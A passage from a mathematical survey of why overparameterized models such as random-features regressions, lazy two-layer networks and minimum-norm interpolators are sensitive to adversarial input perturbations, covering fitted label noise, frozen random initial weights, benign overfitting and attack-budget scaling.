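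But this model cannot learn a linear function. Each of its features is an input coordinate multiplied by the activation's slope at one neuron. Replacing x by −x reverses the signs of both the coordinate and the slope, so the features and the prediction stay the same. A linear target x·β∗ changes sign, so the prediction cannot match it. On data symmetric about zero, the model's best prediction is zero everywhere, and its error sensitivity is at least ‖β∗‖. Its robustness is useful only if the true function is close to even or the labels contain nothing worth learning.

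Dohmatob's experiments include a similar case, infinitely wide models with the absolute value (also an even function) as activation. Their sensitivity stayed flat as n rose from 100 to 1,000. However, his theorem for finite width gives these models a sensitivity of order √n when p is proportional to d. The two results are consistent if the finite-width sensitivity comes from randomness in a limited number of features, which averages out as more features are added.

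### Adversarial training can make extra features harmful

Hassani and Javanmard (2024), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, study random-features models fitted by adversarial training, rather than by ordinary least squares or ridge regression like the models above. The inputs are isotropic and Gaussian, the true function is linear with ‖β∗‖ = 1, and the features are ReLUs shifted to have mean zero. As n, p and d go to infinity with fixed ratios and the attacker's Euclidean budget ε stays fixed, they derive the exact limit of the adversarial error, with the label held fixed, from an optimization over five numbers. Results from gradient descent with d = 100 and n = 300 closely matched the theory.

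When the budget is close to zero, they recover Mei and Montanari's double descent curve. A larger budget changes its shape. With three examples per input dimension, Hassani and Javanmard found the following:

| Label noise τ² | Budget ε | Adversarial error as p/n grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 0.5 | Lowest at a finite p/n above 1, then rises |
| 0.5 | Up to 0.05 | Lowest at a finite p/n above 1, then rises |
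| 0.5 | 1 or more | Rises from 1.5 to a peak past p = n, then falls but stays above 1.5 |

In one setting, with a budget of 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, the error rose over the whole range of p/n.

With strong attacks, every trained model did worse than a model that always predicts zero, which has an error of 1 + τ² (1.5 in the last row). This is largely because the label stays fixed when the attacker changes the input. At ε = 1 and τ² = 0.5, the formula for linear models gives even the true function an adversarial error of 2.63, because the attacker can move the function's output by 1, as much as it typically varies.

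The fixed label does not explain why adding features eventually hurts. When p is much larger than n + d, the model can fit every training label using only the nonlinear remainders of its features, with output weights that cancel the linear response. These weights shrink as p grows. The gradient then shrinks towards zero, which makes the adversarial training loss tiny. With d = 100, n = 300, p = 30,000, τ² = 0.5 and ε = 1, this loss is about 0.04.

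The minimizer of the adversarial loss must do at least this well, so its gradient also goes to zero as p/n grows. Predictions at new inputs then shrink to zero, and the adversarial test error tends to 1 + τ². The resulting model resembles the function made of bumps, which fits the training data smoothly and nothing else. Such a model would do badly even if the true answer varied with the input, because it would miss all of that variation.

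The minimum-norm interpolator behaves differently because it keeps the output weights small without directly penalizing the gradient. Cancelling the linear response would require larger weights, so the interpolator retains that response at any width.

This result is compatible with the law of robustness, which sets a minimum size only for models that fit noisy labels smoothly. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a model with few parameters can have a low Lipschitz constant because it leaves some training error. Bubeck and Sellke likewise suggest that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the law's conclusion.

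### What each result holds fixed

| Result | Models | Measure | Needs label noise | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Any fit below the noise level | Steepest slope anywhere | Yes | Lowers the minimum, as √(nd/p) |
| Dohmatob | Kernel and random-features fits | Average gradient | Yes | Order √n remains |
| Bombari and colleagues, random features | Minimum-norm, p far above n and d | Gradient at a typical input times input length | Yes | Sensitivity remains |
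| Bombari and colleagues, even NTK | Minimum-norm, k between n and d | Same | No | Sensitivity falls, as √(nd/p) |
| Hassani and Javanmard | Adversarially trained random features | Adversarial error, label fixed | No | Can raise the error |

Hassani and Javanmard prove that, in the random-features models they study, the gradient has nearly the same length at all but a negligible fraction of the training inputs, so the difference between an average and a typical gradient matters little. But a single unusual input can determine the steepest slope.

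The size of the perturbation matters more. Dohmatob and Bombari and colleagues call a model robust if it tolerates a perturbation that is a fixed fraction of the input's length. Hassani and Javanmard instead fix the perturbation's length at ε while the inputs have length √d, so the fraction shrinks as d grows. At d = 10,000, a perturbation of length 1 is 1% of the input's length, and it changes the prediction of a model with sensitivity √d, or 100, by about 1. A model with sensitivity √d therefore becomes less robust as d grows if the fraction is fixed, but its robustness does not depend on d if the length is fixed.

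All the measures in the table also include the response the model should have. We need the error sensitivity to find out how much of a model's sensitivity is harmful and what causes the harmful part.

### Separating random features from fitted noise

For Hassani and Javanmard's features and data, but with ordinary minimum-norm fitting, a short calculation separates the two causes. As in Rocks and Mehta's analysis, it treats each feature's nonlinear remainder as independent noise. For given training inputs, the feature matrix Z then has p independent random columns, each with covariance

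Σ = ¼(XXᵀ/d + 0.36 I).

When p exceeds n, the average of (ZZᵀ)⁻¹ over the random weights is Σ⁻¹/(p − n − 1). As p grows, the fit approaches ridge regression on the plain inputs with a penalty of 0.36d. With three examples per dimension and large n, the average squared gradient of prediction minus truth is

0.03 + 0.32τ² + (0.33 + 2.25τ²)/(p/n − 1).

The first two terms come from the limiting ridge regression, which shrinks the true coefficients slightly and fits some of the noise. The last term comes from having a finite number of random features. A similar calculation covers p below n. Averages over the inputs give these values:

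| p/n | Excess error, no noise | Squared error sensitivity, no noise | Excess error, τ² = 0.5 | Squared error sensitivity, τ² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 2.18 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 3.63 | 6.13 | 13.6 |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 3.29 | 6.64 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Infinite | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The random features cause the peak in this example. The peak appears even when the labels contain no noise, and plain regression on the same inputs is far from its own threshold because there are three times as many examples as dimensions. Noise makes the peak more than four times as high.

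The finite number of features also raises squared error sensitivity 2.25 times as much as it raises excess error. A ReLU's nonlinear remainder contributes little to its value but much more to its slope, because the slope jumps from 0 to 1. The previous section's projection picture omitted these random slopes from the gradient.

Past the threshold, adding features reduces the sensitivity caused by their randomness. In the units Bombari and colleagues use, this part of the sensitivity falls roughly as √(nd/p), the rate in the law of robustness. With an even activation, the features have no linear part, so only this kind of sensitivity remains. This is consistent with the falling curves in their experiments.

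The model fits noise at any width, so extra features cannot remove the sensitivity this causes. In the infinite-width limit at τ² = 0.5, fitted noise accounts for 0.16 of the squared error sensitivity of 0.19. This total is still lower than the 0.25 for plain least squares on the same data, because the nonlinear remainders act as a ridge penalty. Without noise, the infinitely wide model is slightly less sensitive than the true function, with a squared prediction sensitivity of 0.74 compared with 1.

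## Sensitivity left over from random initialization

A linear model can start training with all its weights at zero, but a neural network can't, because hidden neurons with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay identical. Its weights therefore start at random values. If training leaves some of those values unchanged, the network keeps responding to its inputs in ways it didn't learn from the data. This is the most literal form of the claim that unlearned features make a model vulnerable.

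### Why untrained networks are sensitive

A small change to the input can flip the sign of a linear function with random weights. If w points in a random direction in d dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to any given input x, and |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. A step of length t along w changes the output by t‖w‖, so a step of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to flip the sign. This step is 3.6% of ‖x‖ for a 784-pixel image and 0.26% for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values.

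Random ReLU networks behave similarly. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that small perturbations flip the sign of a random network's output when each layer is much narrower than the one before, which for a two-layer network means far fewer neurons than input dimensions. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri et al., 2021) extended the result to two-layer networks with more neurons than dimensions, provided the number of neurons is not exponential in the input dimension d. It also showed that one gradient step on the input is enough to find the perturbation.

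Their network has k neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/√k) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

where each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random and each wⱼ is a random vector of length about 1. For an input of length √d, both the output and its gradient have a typical size that doesn't depend on d. A step of constant length therefore flips the sign, as long as the gradient barely changes along the way. With a smooth φ this holds because the second derivatives are only of order 1/√d.

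The ReLU has a kink, so Bubeck and colleagues bound the number of neurons that switch on or off instead. A step of length R in a fixed direction changes a neuron's input, which is typically about 1, by about R/√d. Only a fraction of order R/√d of the neurons switch, which is about 0.3% for R = 1 and d = 10,000. The network is therefore almost linear over distances much shorter than √d. Bubeck and colleagues see this as theoretical support for Goodfellow and colleagues' view that linear behaviour is enough to make a network vulnerable. For ReLU networks, the direction Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, which is the same for every input, also works in place of the gradient.

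In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved a similar result for networks of any fixed depth, again with a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d. Layer widths may vary, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. Their proof follows a small ball of inputs through the network and shows that few neurons in each layer switch on or off anywhere in the ball. At each layer, the narrowest layer up to that point limits the dimension of the ball's image, which limits the number of cases the proof has to control. The result also needs a limit on depth, because a random network whose depth grows polynomially with d can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

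*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) reaches the same conclusion without using near-linearity. The argument is simplest for a fully connected network with an odd activation function such as tanh. Rotating the input has the same effect as redrawing the random first layer, so any input behaves like a random point on a sphere. Because the network is odd, its output is positive on one half of the sphere and negative on the other, except at points where it is zero. In high dimensions, any region that covers half of a sphere is within a few multiples of ‖x‖/√d of nearly every point on the sphere.

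With odd activations, only the first layer has to be random, and the later layers can be anything that does not depend on it. Training breaks this condition because it fits the later layers to the first layer's output. For ReLU networks, Daniely's result requires every layer to be random and the depth to be fixed, but places no upper limit on width. The convolutional version for ReLUs also requires many channels at each input position, so it does not cover a colour image with three channels per pixel.

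The simpler proof gives looser numbers and doesn't show how to find the perturbation. For a fully connected network with 784 inputs, it guarantees with 95% probability that some perturbation of about 39% of the input's norm will flip the output's sign. For a wide two-layer ReLU network, the near-linear calculation gives 7%.

If the true function is linear and the inputs are isotropic, even a model with exactly the right coefficients changes sign under a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d, so this sensitivity is not a fault in itself. It is a fault in the untrained network because its direction is unrelated to the labels. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether randomly initialized networks stay nearly linear after training. Even if they do, training might replace the random slope with a correct one.

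### Training on data that fill only part of the input space

Melamed and colleagues identify a case in which training cannot remove all of the random slope. Their data lie in a linear subspace of the d-dimensional input space, with ℓ dimensions orthogonal to it. The network has k ReLU neurons, and its first-layer weights are initialized with the standard variance of 1/d. Gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent trains the first layer to separate two classes, while the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√k.

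As in linear regression, the part of each neuron's weights outside the data subspace stays at its random starting value. The part inside the subspace can change freely during training, so the network's features are part learned and part random.

For an input x in the subspace, only the learned part affects which neurons are active, and only the learned part affects the output. The gradient of the output, however, also has a component outside the subspace. It is the sum of the active neurons' frozen parts, each multiplied by its output weight of ±1/√k. The frozen parts played no role in training, so they are still independent random vectors, and their sum is easy to calculate. If a fraction α of the neurons is active, its length is about

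√(αℓ/d).

Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least 1/√2 times its typical value with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). When half the neurons are active and the data lie in 32 of 784 dimensions, the typical length is 0.69. The formula does not include the number of training examples or the amount of label noise.

A step outside the subspace moves the input away from the data of both classes, so Melamed and colleagues treat any resulting change in prediction as an error. No one could tell from the data whether the true label depends on those directions. Even if it does, the network's response to them is random and would match the true label only by chance.

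### How large the perturbation must be

If the network were exactly linear outside the subspace, flipping its prediction would take a step of length equal to the output divided by the size of the gradient, or about 1.4 times the output in this example. Inputs whose coordinates are typically of size 1 have length 28, so the step is small by comparison if the output is small. Melamed and colleagues argue that the output stays small for the training points closest to the decision boundary. They train with the logistic loss, whose gradient shrinks exponentially as the output grows, so training effectively stops once the outputs at those points reach about log²d.

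Neurons switch on and off as the input moves, so a large gradient does not guarantee a nearby change of sign. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that an adversarial perturbation exists. They add up the frozen parts of all the neurons, giving each the sign of its output weight, and move the input along this sum or against it. If the prediction is positive, moving against the sum raises the input to every neuron with a negative output weight and to no neuron with a positive one. The output therefore falls, and it becomes negative if the move is long enough. As in the untrained networks, one direction works for every input and only the required distance varies.

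For this to work, each neuron's response to its own frozen part must outweigh its response to all the others. Its own part contributes about ℓ/d and the others together about √(kℓ)/d, so ℓ must be much larger than k. The exact condition in the theorem is

ℓ ≥ 32(k − 1) log(k²d).

The theorem allows at most three neurons for inputs with 784 pixels and about 200 for inputs with 150,528 values. Melamed and colleagues call this a technical limitation of the proof. The theorem's bound on the perturbation is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and have the helpful sign, and ℓ is close to d, the bound is 45 times the output, compared with 1.4 times for the linear estimate when half the neurons are active. The theorem proves that the effect exists in high dimensions, but experiments are needed to measure its size in ordinary networks.

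### Smaller starting weights and weight penalties

Since the frozen parts keep their initial size, smaller initial weights make the network less sensitive outside the subspace. With initial weights of typical size s, the gradient outside the subspace is at most s√(2αℓ) with high probability. Dividing the standard initial weights by √(2d), or about 40 for 784 pixels, lowers this bound to 1/√d. Flipping an output of about 1 then takes a perturbation of order √d, which is comparable to the length of the input.

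An L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the first-layer weights also shrinks the frozen parts, as a ridge penalty does in linear regression. Each step of size η multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, which Melamed and colleagues used in one experiment, shrinking the frozen parts by a factor of 40 would take about 37,000 steps, whereas initializing with smaller weights makes them smaller from the start.

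Melamed and colleagues first illustrated both remedies on very small datasets. They trained both layers of a two-layer network with 100 neurons and a standard initialization on seven points along a diagonal line in the plane. A fairly small step perpendicular to the line crossed the decision boundary. Either dividing the starting weights by three or adding the L2 penalty moved the boundary much farther away. With 25 points on a plane in three dimensions and 400 neurons, either remedy left the boundary almost perpendicular to the data plane. A five-layer network trained on the seven points gave similar results, although the theorems cover only two-layer networks.

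### Quadratic targets with unlimited data

In those experiments the data never varied in some directions. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) studies the opposite case, with isotropic Gaussian inputs and infinitely many examples, so every input direction is well sampled and label noise averages out. There is no interpolation threshold, because a finite number of features can't match an infinite number of examples. Any sensitivity must therefore have a different cause from the double descent peak.

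The true function is quadratic, f∗(x) = x·Bx − tr B, where B is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … ≥ b_d ≥ 0 and tr B is their sum. Dohmatob and Bietti compare three ways of training a two-layer network whose number of neurons k is proportional to d. In full training, the neurons square their inputs, and stochastic gradient descent updates the first layer. The network converges to the best approximation of B that k neurons can represent, which keeps the k largest eigenvalues and drops the rest.

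Let E be the test error divided by the variance of the true function, and let S be the model's average squared gradient divided by the true function's. For the fully trained network,

S = (b₁² + … + b_k²)/(b₁² + … + b_d²) and E = 1 − S.

So E + S = 1, and lower test error always comes with higher sensitivity. If the eigenvalues are 3, 1, 1 and 1, a network with one neuron learns the first and has E = 0.25 and S = 0.75. A second neuron lowers E to 0.17 and raises S to 0.83.

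This is not evidence of harmful sensitivity, though Dohmatob and Bietti describe it as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With Gaussian inputs, the average squared gradient of a quadratic function is twice its variance, so S is the share of the true variation that the model reproduces and E is the share it misses. The same rule applies to the difference between the model and the true function, so the average squared gradient of that difference, divided by that of the true function, is exactly E. If the true answer changes with the input, accuracy and robustness therefore improve together.

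The other two methods, random features and lazy training, leave the hidden weights at or near their random values. Dohmatob and Bietti first analyse lazy training without the initialization term, which is the function the network computes before training. The values of E in the table are calculated with error formulas from earlier work by Ghorbani and colleagues, for a true function that depends equally on a quarter of the input directions. The neurons square their inputs and the random weights are isotropic.

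| Neurons per input dimension, k/d | Fully trained | Lazy, no initialization term | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Very large | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

All these models are quadratic least-squares fits, so S is again 1 − E. None is more sensitive than the target function, and the random-features model, which learns the least, is the least sensitive. Its error would fall towards zero at large k/d if the random weights were concentrated in the directions that matter. Random hidden weights alone therefore do not make a model too sensitive when the data determine how to combine them.

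### When the starting function survives training

A real network does not begin at zero, so Dohmatob and Bietti add the initialization term to the lazy model. According to their theorem, this leaves the test error unchanged but increases the average squared gradient by that of the untrained network. If this were right, random initialization would make a network more sensitive even with unlimited data and no unseen directions.

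The claim about sensitivity cannot hold for a fully optimized model. When k is at least d, the test error is zero, so the model equals the true function and has the same gradient. The proof calculates the gradient of the learned correction but omits the starting function to which the correction is added. When both are included, the extra term cancels, because the correction can reproduce the starting function and subtract it. Dohmatob and Bietti's simulations match their formula, presumably because the simulations also measure only the correction.

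In the random-features model, Dohmatob and Bietti do find a way for the starting values to survive. They add a ridge penalty λ on the distance between the output weights and their random starting point, as a stand-in for stopping training early. Let U be the matrix of average products between pairs of features. In a direction where U has eigenvalue u, a fraction

λ/(u + λ)

of the starting value remains. For λ = 0.01, this is 1% when u = 1 but 50% when u = 0.01. The leftover part increases both test error and sensitivity, and it vanishes as λ goes to zero. This penalty has the opposite effect to the one that Melamed and colleagues use, because it pulls the weights towards their random start instead of towards zero.

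When data is finite, part of the starting function can remain even without early stopping. With fewer examples than features, the learned correction cancels the starting function at the training inputs but not necessarily elsewhere. Bombari and colleagues avoided this problem by building their lazy network with pairs of neurons whose outputs cancel at initialization.

### Where attacks on trained networks point

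If frozen weights cause a network's adversarial examples, the most effective perturbations should point largely outside the data subspace, and smaller starting weights should make the network harder to attack. Melamed and colleagues tested these predictions in 2023 with three-layer networks and two datasets. One consisted of random points on a sphere in 28 of 784 dimensions. The other was MNIST, projected onto the 32 directions in which the digits vary most.

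In one experiment, researchers divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors, trained the networks, and attacked 200 points with repeated gradient steps. They ran the attack inside the data subspace, at right angles to it, and without restriction. With smaller starting weights, the right-angle and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, while attacks inside the subspace hardly changed.

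The result for unrestricted attacks is the most informative, since those attacks could have used either kind of direction. For a locally linear network, the shortest perturbation has a length D given by

1/D² = 1/D_in² + 1/D_out²,

where D_in and D_out are the shortest lengths inside and outside the subspace. If D_in = 3 and D_out = 1, then D = 0.95 and 90% of the perturbation's squared length lies outside. Dividing the starting weights by five raises D_out to 5 and D to 2.6, and the share outside falls to 26%. Smaller starting weights can therefore help only until D reaches D_in. The remaining vulnerability comes from weights that the network did learn.

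Projecting MNIST onto 32 dimensions removed all variance from the other 752 directions, unlike in the original images. In the original images, 153 directions hold 95% of the variance, and the average variance per direction is about 80 times lower in the rest. For CIFAR-10, it is about 250 times lower. Weights in these low-variance directions do train, but slowly, so many may still be close to their random initial values when training stops.

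The frozen parts of the weights remain even when a network learns its hidden features. In a fully connected network of any depth, plain gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to each first-layer neuron's weights. Training the later layers changes how strongly the frozen parts affect the output, but not the parts themselves.

Two common practices weaken this argument. The Adam optimizer rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its updates can leave the data subspace. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so its weights stay frozen only in directions in which no image patch varies. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights, and a few photographs contain enough different patches to determine all of them. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks and data on curved surfaces to future work.

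They also cite 2021 experiments by Shamir and co-workers in which a trained classifier's decision boundary stayed close to the surface on which the data lay, so very small steps off the surface changed the prediction. This fits the frozen-weights account, but it doesn't rule out the mechanism Tanay and Griffin describe, in which the boundary tilts along directions of low variance.

Leftover starting values are not necessary for adversarial examples either. Melamed and colleagues note that Vardi and co-workers proved in 2022 that two-layer ReLU networks trained indefinitely on nearly perpendicular inputs become vulnerable at every training point. With the logistic loss, the learned weights keep growing while the frozen ones stay the same size, so the starting values eventually become negligible. The vulnerability in that theorem comes from the solution that training converges toward.

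### Why frozen weights produce no peak

Frozen starting values and the double descent peak both depend on directions that the data leave poorly determined, but they change differently with the number of features. The table shows this for linear regression on isotropic Gaussian data, where the random starting coefficients have a total squared length of about 1 and the label noise has variance 0.25. It gives the average amount that the starting coefficients and the label noise each add to the squared error sensitivity.

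| γ = p/n | From fitted label noise | From frozen starting values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.50 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

Fitted noise peaks at the threshold, while the contribution of the frozen values is zero there and grows as 1 − 1/γ beyond it. So a model with many more features than examples can be well past the peak and still keep most of its random starting vector.

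With isotropic inputs, both contributions also increase the test error by the same amounts. In the setting of Melamed and colleagues, frozen weights add nothing to the test error, because the test inputs lie in the same subspace as the training inputs and have no component along the frozen weights. More examples from that subspace would not reduce the sensitivity these weights cause, although they would eventually take an unregularized regression past its error peak.

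## When test error falls but sensitivity does not

Past the interpolation peak, a linear model can predict ordinary inputs well and still change its prediction sharply when an input is slightly perturbed. This is a serious objection to the idea that test error and sensitivity share a cause, because removing a shared cause should lower both. Whether the objection holds depends on where the remaining sensitivity comes from.

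### Coefficient errors in low-variance directions

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. Narang (2024), in *Classification vs Regression in Overparameterized Regimes*, writes the excess error as

(β̂ − β∗)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β∗).

In a direction where the features have variance λ, a coefficient error of c therefore adds λc² to the excess error and, regardless of λ, c² to the squared error sensitivity. In Ribeiro and Schön's matching formulas for label noise, noise of variance τ² adds τ² tr((XᵀX)⁺Σ) to the test error and τ² tr((XᵀX)⁺) to the squared length of β̂, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The two amounts are equal when Σ is the identity matrix, as in the earlier table for isotropic data.

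Suppose 100 training examples have one strong feature with variance 1 and 10,000 weak features with variance 10⁻⁶ each. The label is the strong feature plus noise of variance 0.25, so the weak features are irrelevant to the label. With about 100 times as many features as examples, the model is far past the threshold.

The weak parts of the training inputs each have length about 0.1 and are nearly orthogonal, so they give the data matrix 99 singular values of about 0.1. The minimum-norm fit divides label errors of typical size 0.5 by these values, which produces 99 coefficient errors of about 5. Together these coefficient errors give an error sensitivity of √(99 × 25), or about 50, but add only 2,500 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0025 to the excess error. Noise in the strong coefficient adds another 0.0025.

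| Variance of each weak feature | Excess error | Error sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.005 | 5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 | 50 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 | 500 |

Dividing the weak features' variance by 100 multiplies the coefficient errors by 10 and leaves the test error unchanged. In the middle row, a perturbation of length 0.02 can change the prediction by 1, while the true answer changes by at most 0.02.

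These errors come from label noise magnified by small singular values, which also causes the double descent peak. But an ordinary test input extends only about 0.001 along each of these directions, so the large coefficients rarely matter until an attacker moves the input. Fitted noise can therefore cause both high test error and adversarial vulnerability, but low test error does not show that the noise is gone.

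How alarming this is depends on what counts as a small perturbation. A step of 0.02 is 2% of a typical input's length but 20 times the data's usual spread in the direction of the step. If steps were limited relative to that spread (formally, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε²), the error could change by at most ε times the square root of the excess error, so a low test error would guarantee robustness. The sensitivity is still a concern because real attackers need not stay within that limit, and a person looking at an image may not notice when they exceed it.

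### Attack budgets and feature scaling

Ribeiro and Schön's bounds imply that if test error tends to zero as a modeller adds features, adversarial error grows without limit exactly when ε‖β̂‖∗ does. They give an example in which adversarial error grows this way even though the coefficients are nearly optimal.

The label y comes from a standard normal distribution, and each of p features equals y/√p plus independent noise with standard deviation 1/√p. An input's typical length is about 1.4 for any p. A model that gives every feature the coefficient 1/√p averages out the noise, so its test error is 1/p. Its coefficient vector has a Euclidean length of 1, but the coefficients' absolute values sum to √p. With p = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the test error is 0.0001. An attack that can change the input by a Euclidean distance of 0.1 raises the error to about 0.01, and one that can change every coordinate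 by 0.1 raises it to about 100.

The shared explanation does not cover this case, because neither noise nor random initialization set these coefficients. The per-coordinate attack is large, though. A typical coordinate has size 0.014, so a change of 0.1 is seven times as large, and the whole perturbation, with length 10, is seven times as long as the input. If the budget shrank in proportion to the coordinates, the damage would stop growing. Ribeiro and Schön point out that the most extreme results come from this kind of mismatch, in which the attack limits the change to each coordinate while the scaling fixes the input's Euclidean length. They add that influential arguments often contain the mismatch without making it explicit, including Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up.

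Feature scaling matters because it changes the effect of an attack with a fixed budget. Dividing every input by η multiplies the fitted coefficients by η, which leaves all predictions unchanged but has the same effect as multiplying the attacker's budget by η. Ribeiro and Schön consider two natural choices of η for isotropic features with variance 1. Dividing by √p keeps the input's Euclidean length constant as p grows, and dividing by √(log p) keeps its largest coordinate roughly constant.

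With the √p scaling, the squared length of the minimum-norm coefficients no longer falls to zero as p grows. It tends to n(‖β∗‖² + τ²), where β∗ is the true vector before scaling, so it increases with the number of examples, n. More data can therefore make a model easier to attack when the label stays fixed. Part of that increase is useful, however, because n‖β∗‖² is the share of the true response that the model has learned, and only nτ² is fitted noise.

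Isotropic data may be a poor test because the lowest test error can occur below the threshold. Ribeiro and Schön therefore also simulated features that were noisy measurements of 20 hidden variables, with 200 training examples. Test error kept falling past the threshold, and so did the error under Euclidean attack with either scaling. Under per-coordinate attack, the error grew in proportion to p with the √p scaling but stayed roughly constant with the √(log p) scaling.

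Regularization helped only when its norm matched the attack. In a similar simulation with the √p scaling, the sum of the absolute coefficients kept growing under ridge regression at every penalty tested, while the lasso and per-coordinate adversarial training stopped the growth. These results limit the shared explanation but do not refute it. Correct coefficients spread over many features can also make a model easy to attack, but the growth disappears when the attack budget scales with the size of the features.

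### Benign overfitting when the truth is robust

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that the pattern in the strong-and-weak-feature example is general. The setting is linear regression with independent label noise and a Euclidean attack. The true coefficient vector has bounded length, so the true function is robust.

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the features along the eigenvectors of Σ. Benign overfitting requires a few strong directions, far fewer than n, to contain nearly all of the signal. The remaining directions must be numerous and similar enough in variance that their effective number, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², is far larger than n. The fit can then spread the label noise over so many weak directions that it hardly affects ordinary predictions.

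Let T be the total variance of the weak directions. Hao and Zhang show that the squared length of the minimum-norm coefficients is at least of order

nτ²/T.

In the earlier example T is 0.01, so the formula gives 100 × 0.25/0.01 = 2,500, which matches the direct calculation. If the noise variance is much larger than T/n, the bound and the adversarial error for any fixed budget both tend to infinity as n grows, while the excess error tends to zero.

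Hao and Zhang define adversarial error with the true answer fixed at its value for the original input. The error would still diverge if the answer moved with the input, because the answer can move by at most ε‖β∗‖, which stays bounded. They also note that without label noise the fit is a projection of the true coefficients and is always robust. The divergence therefore comes from fitted noise, and the theorem refines the shared explanation in the same way as the algebra does. It refutes only the stronger claim that sensitivity must fall whenever test error does.

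The divergence can also be slow. In one of their examples, the variances are λᵢ = i^(−1−1/√n) and the noise variance is n^(−1/4). Up to constant factors, the bound on squared coefficient length is n^(1/4), and the noise contributes n^(−3/4) to the excess error. For 10,000 examples these are 10 and 0.001. In another example, with λᵢ = 1/i and noise variance 1/log n, the bound is n^(1/4)/log n, which is about 1 for 10,000 examples and does not reach 10 until n is about two billion. A theorem about the limit of infinite data need not imply severe vulnerability at realistic sample sizes. The severity depends on how little total variance the weak directions have.

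Hao and Zhang present their result as disproving a conjecture, suggested by the law of robustness, that overparameterization helps when overfitting is benign. Their result does not contradict the law, which sets only a minimum sensitivity.

### Whether a ridge penalty can restore robustness

In the strong-and-weak-feature example, a ridge penalty of λ = 1 reduces error sensitivity from 50 to 0.5 and roughly halves the excess error, from 0.005 to 0.0026. The penalty barely affects the strong direction, whose squared singular value is about 100.

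This works because the strong variances are much larger than the weak ones. Hao and Zhang prove that ridge regression faces a trade-off when the variances and the true coefficients both decline slowly and the noise is neither too weak nor too strong. For each choice of penalty, as n grows, either the adversarial error diverges or the ratio of the test error to that of the unpenalized fit does.

A model may still do well on both measures, because the trade-off concerns how quickly test error falls. In the example with variances i^(−1−1/√n), a suitable penalty keeps the adversarial error bounded while the excess error still tends to zero, though more slowly. Hao and Zhang add that if the variances or the true coefficients decline rapidly, a modeller can get both accuracy and robustness by keeping a few important directions and discarding the rest, although it is hard to know how many to keep.

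### The same result for lazy networks

Hao and Zhang extend their theorem to two-layer ReLU networks in the lazy regime, where the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model applies. Training updates both layers, and the network could represent the true function by moving its weights a bounded distance from their random starting values. The input dimension must be far larger than the number of examples, and the number of neurons far larger than the square of the input dimension.

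Under these conditions, the kernel matrix is close to a linear one. Apart from a constant term, it is proportional to

XXᵀ + (1 − 1/π) l I,

where X contains the raw inputs and l is their total variance. The network therefore behaves much like ridge regression on the inputs, with a penalty of about 0.68l that comes from the ReLU's nonlinearity. This built-in penalty reduces the sensitivity but does not remove it. If T is again the total variance of the weak directions, the adversarial error is at least of order ε²τ²nT/l².

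In their example for this setting, the bound grows as n^(1/5), which is about 6 for 10,000 examples, while excess error tends to zero. The proof accounts for the gradient of the untrained network, which stays bounded, so the growth comes from noise the network has fitted, not from its random initialization.

In classification, benign overfitting does not always destroy robustness. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) studies adversarially trained linear classifiers on data from a mixture of sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. It proves that these classifiers can overfit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible ordinary and adversarial error, provided the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider this result consistent with their own theorem because it applies when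 the noise level is low.

### Clean labels and rapidly varying features

Label noise is not always necessary for this sensitivity. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) studies a model whose features are sine and cosine waves of a single input coordinate, at many frequencies. The labels contain no errors, and the model has every feature it needs. The attacker can change only the input, not the features directly. Even so, the fitted function can have sharp dips beside the training points.

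The cause is aliasing, the effect that Transtrum and colleagues generalized. Take 100 training points spaced evenly along an interval of length 1, and let the true label be 1 everywhere. A constant function fits these labels, but so does any cosine that completes a whole number of cycles between neighbouring points. The minimum-norm fit mixes all of these functions in proportions that depend on how the modeller scales the features. Suppose it gives the constant a share s = 0.1 and divides the rest equally among 100 cosines. Then

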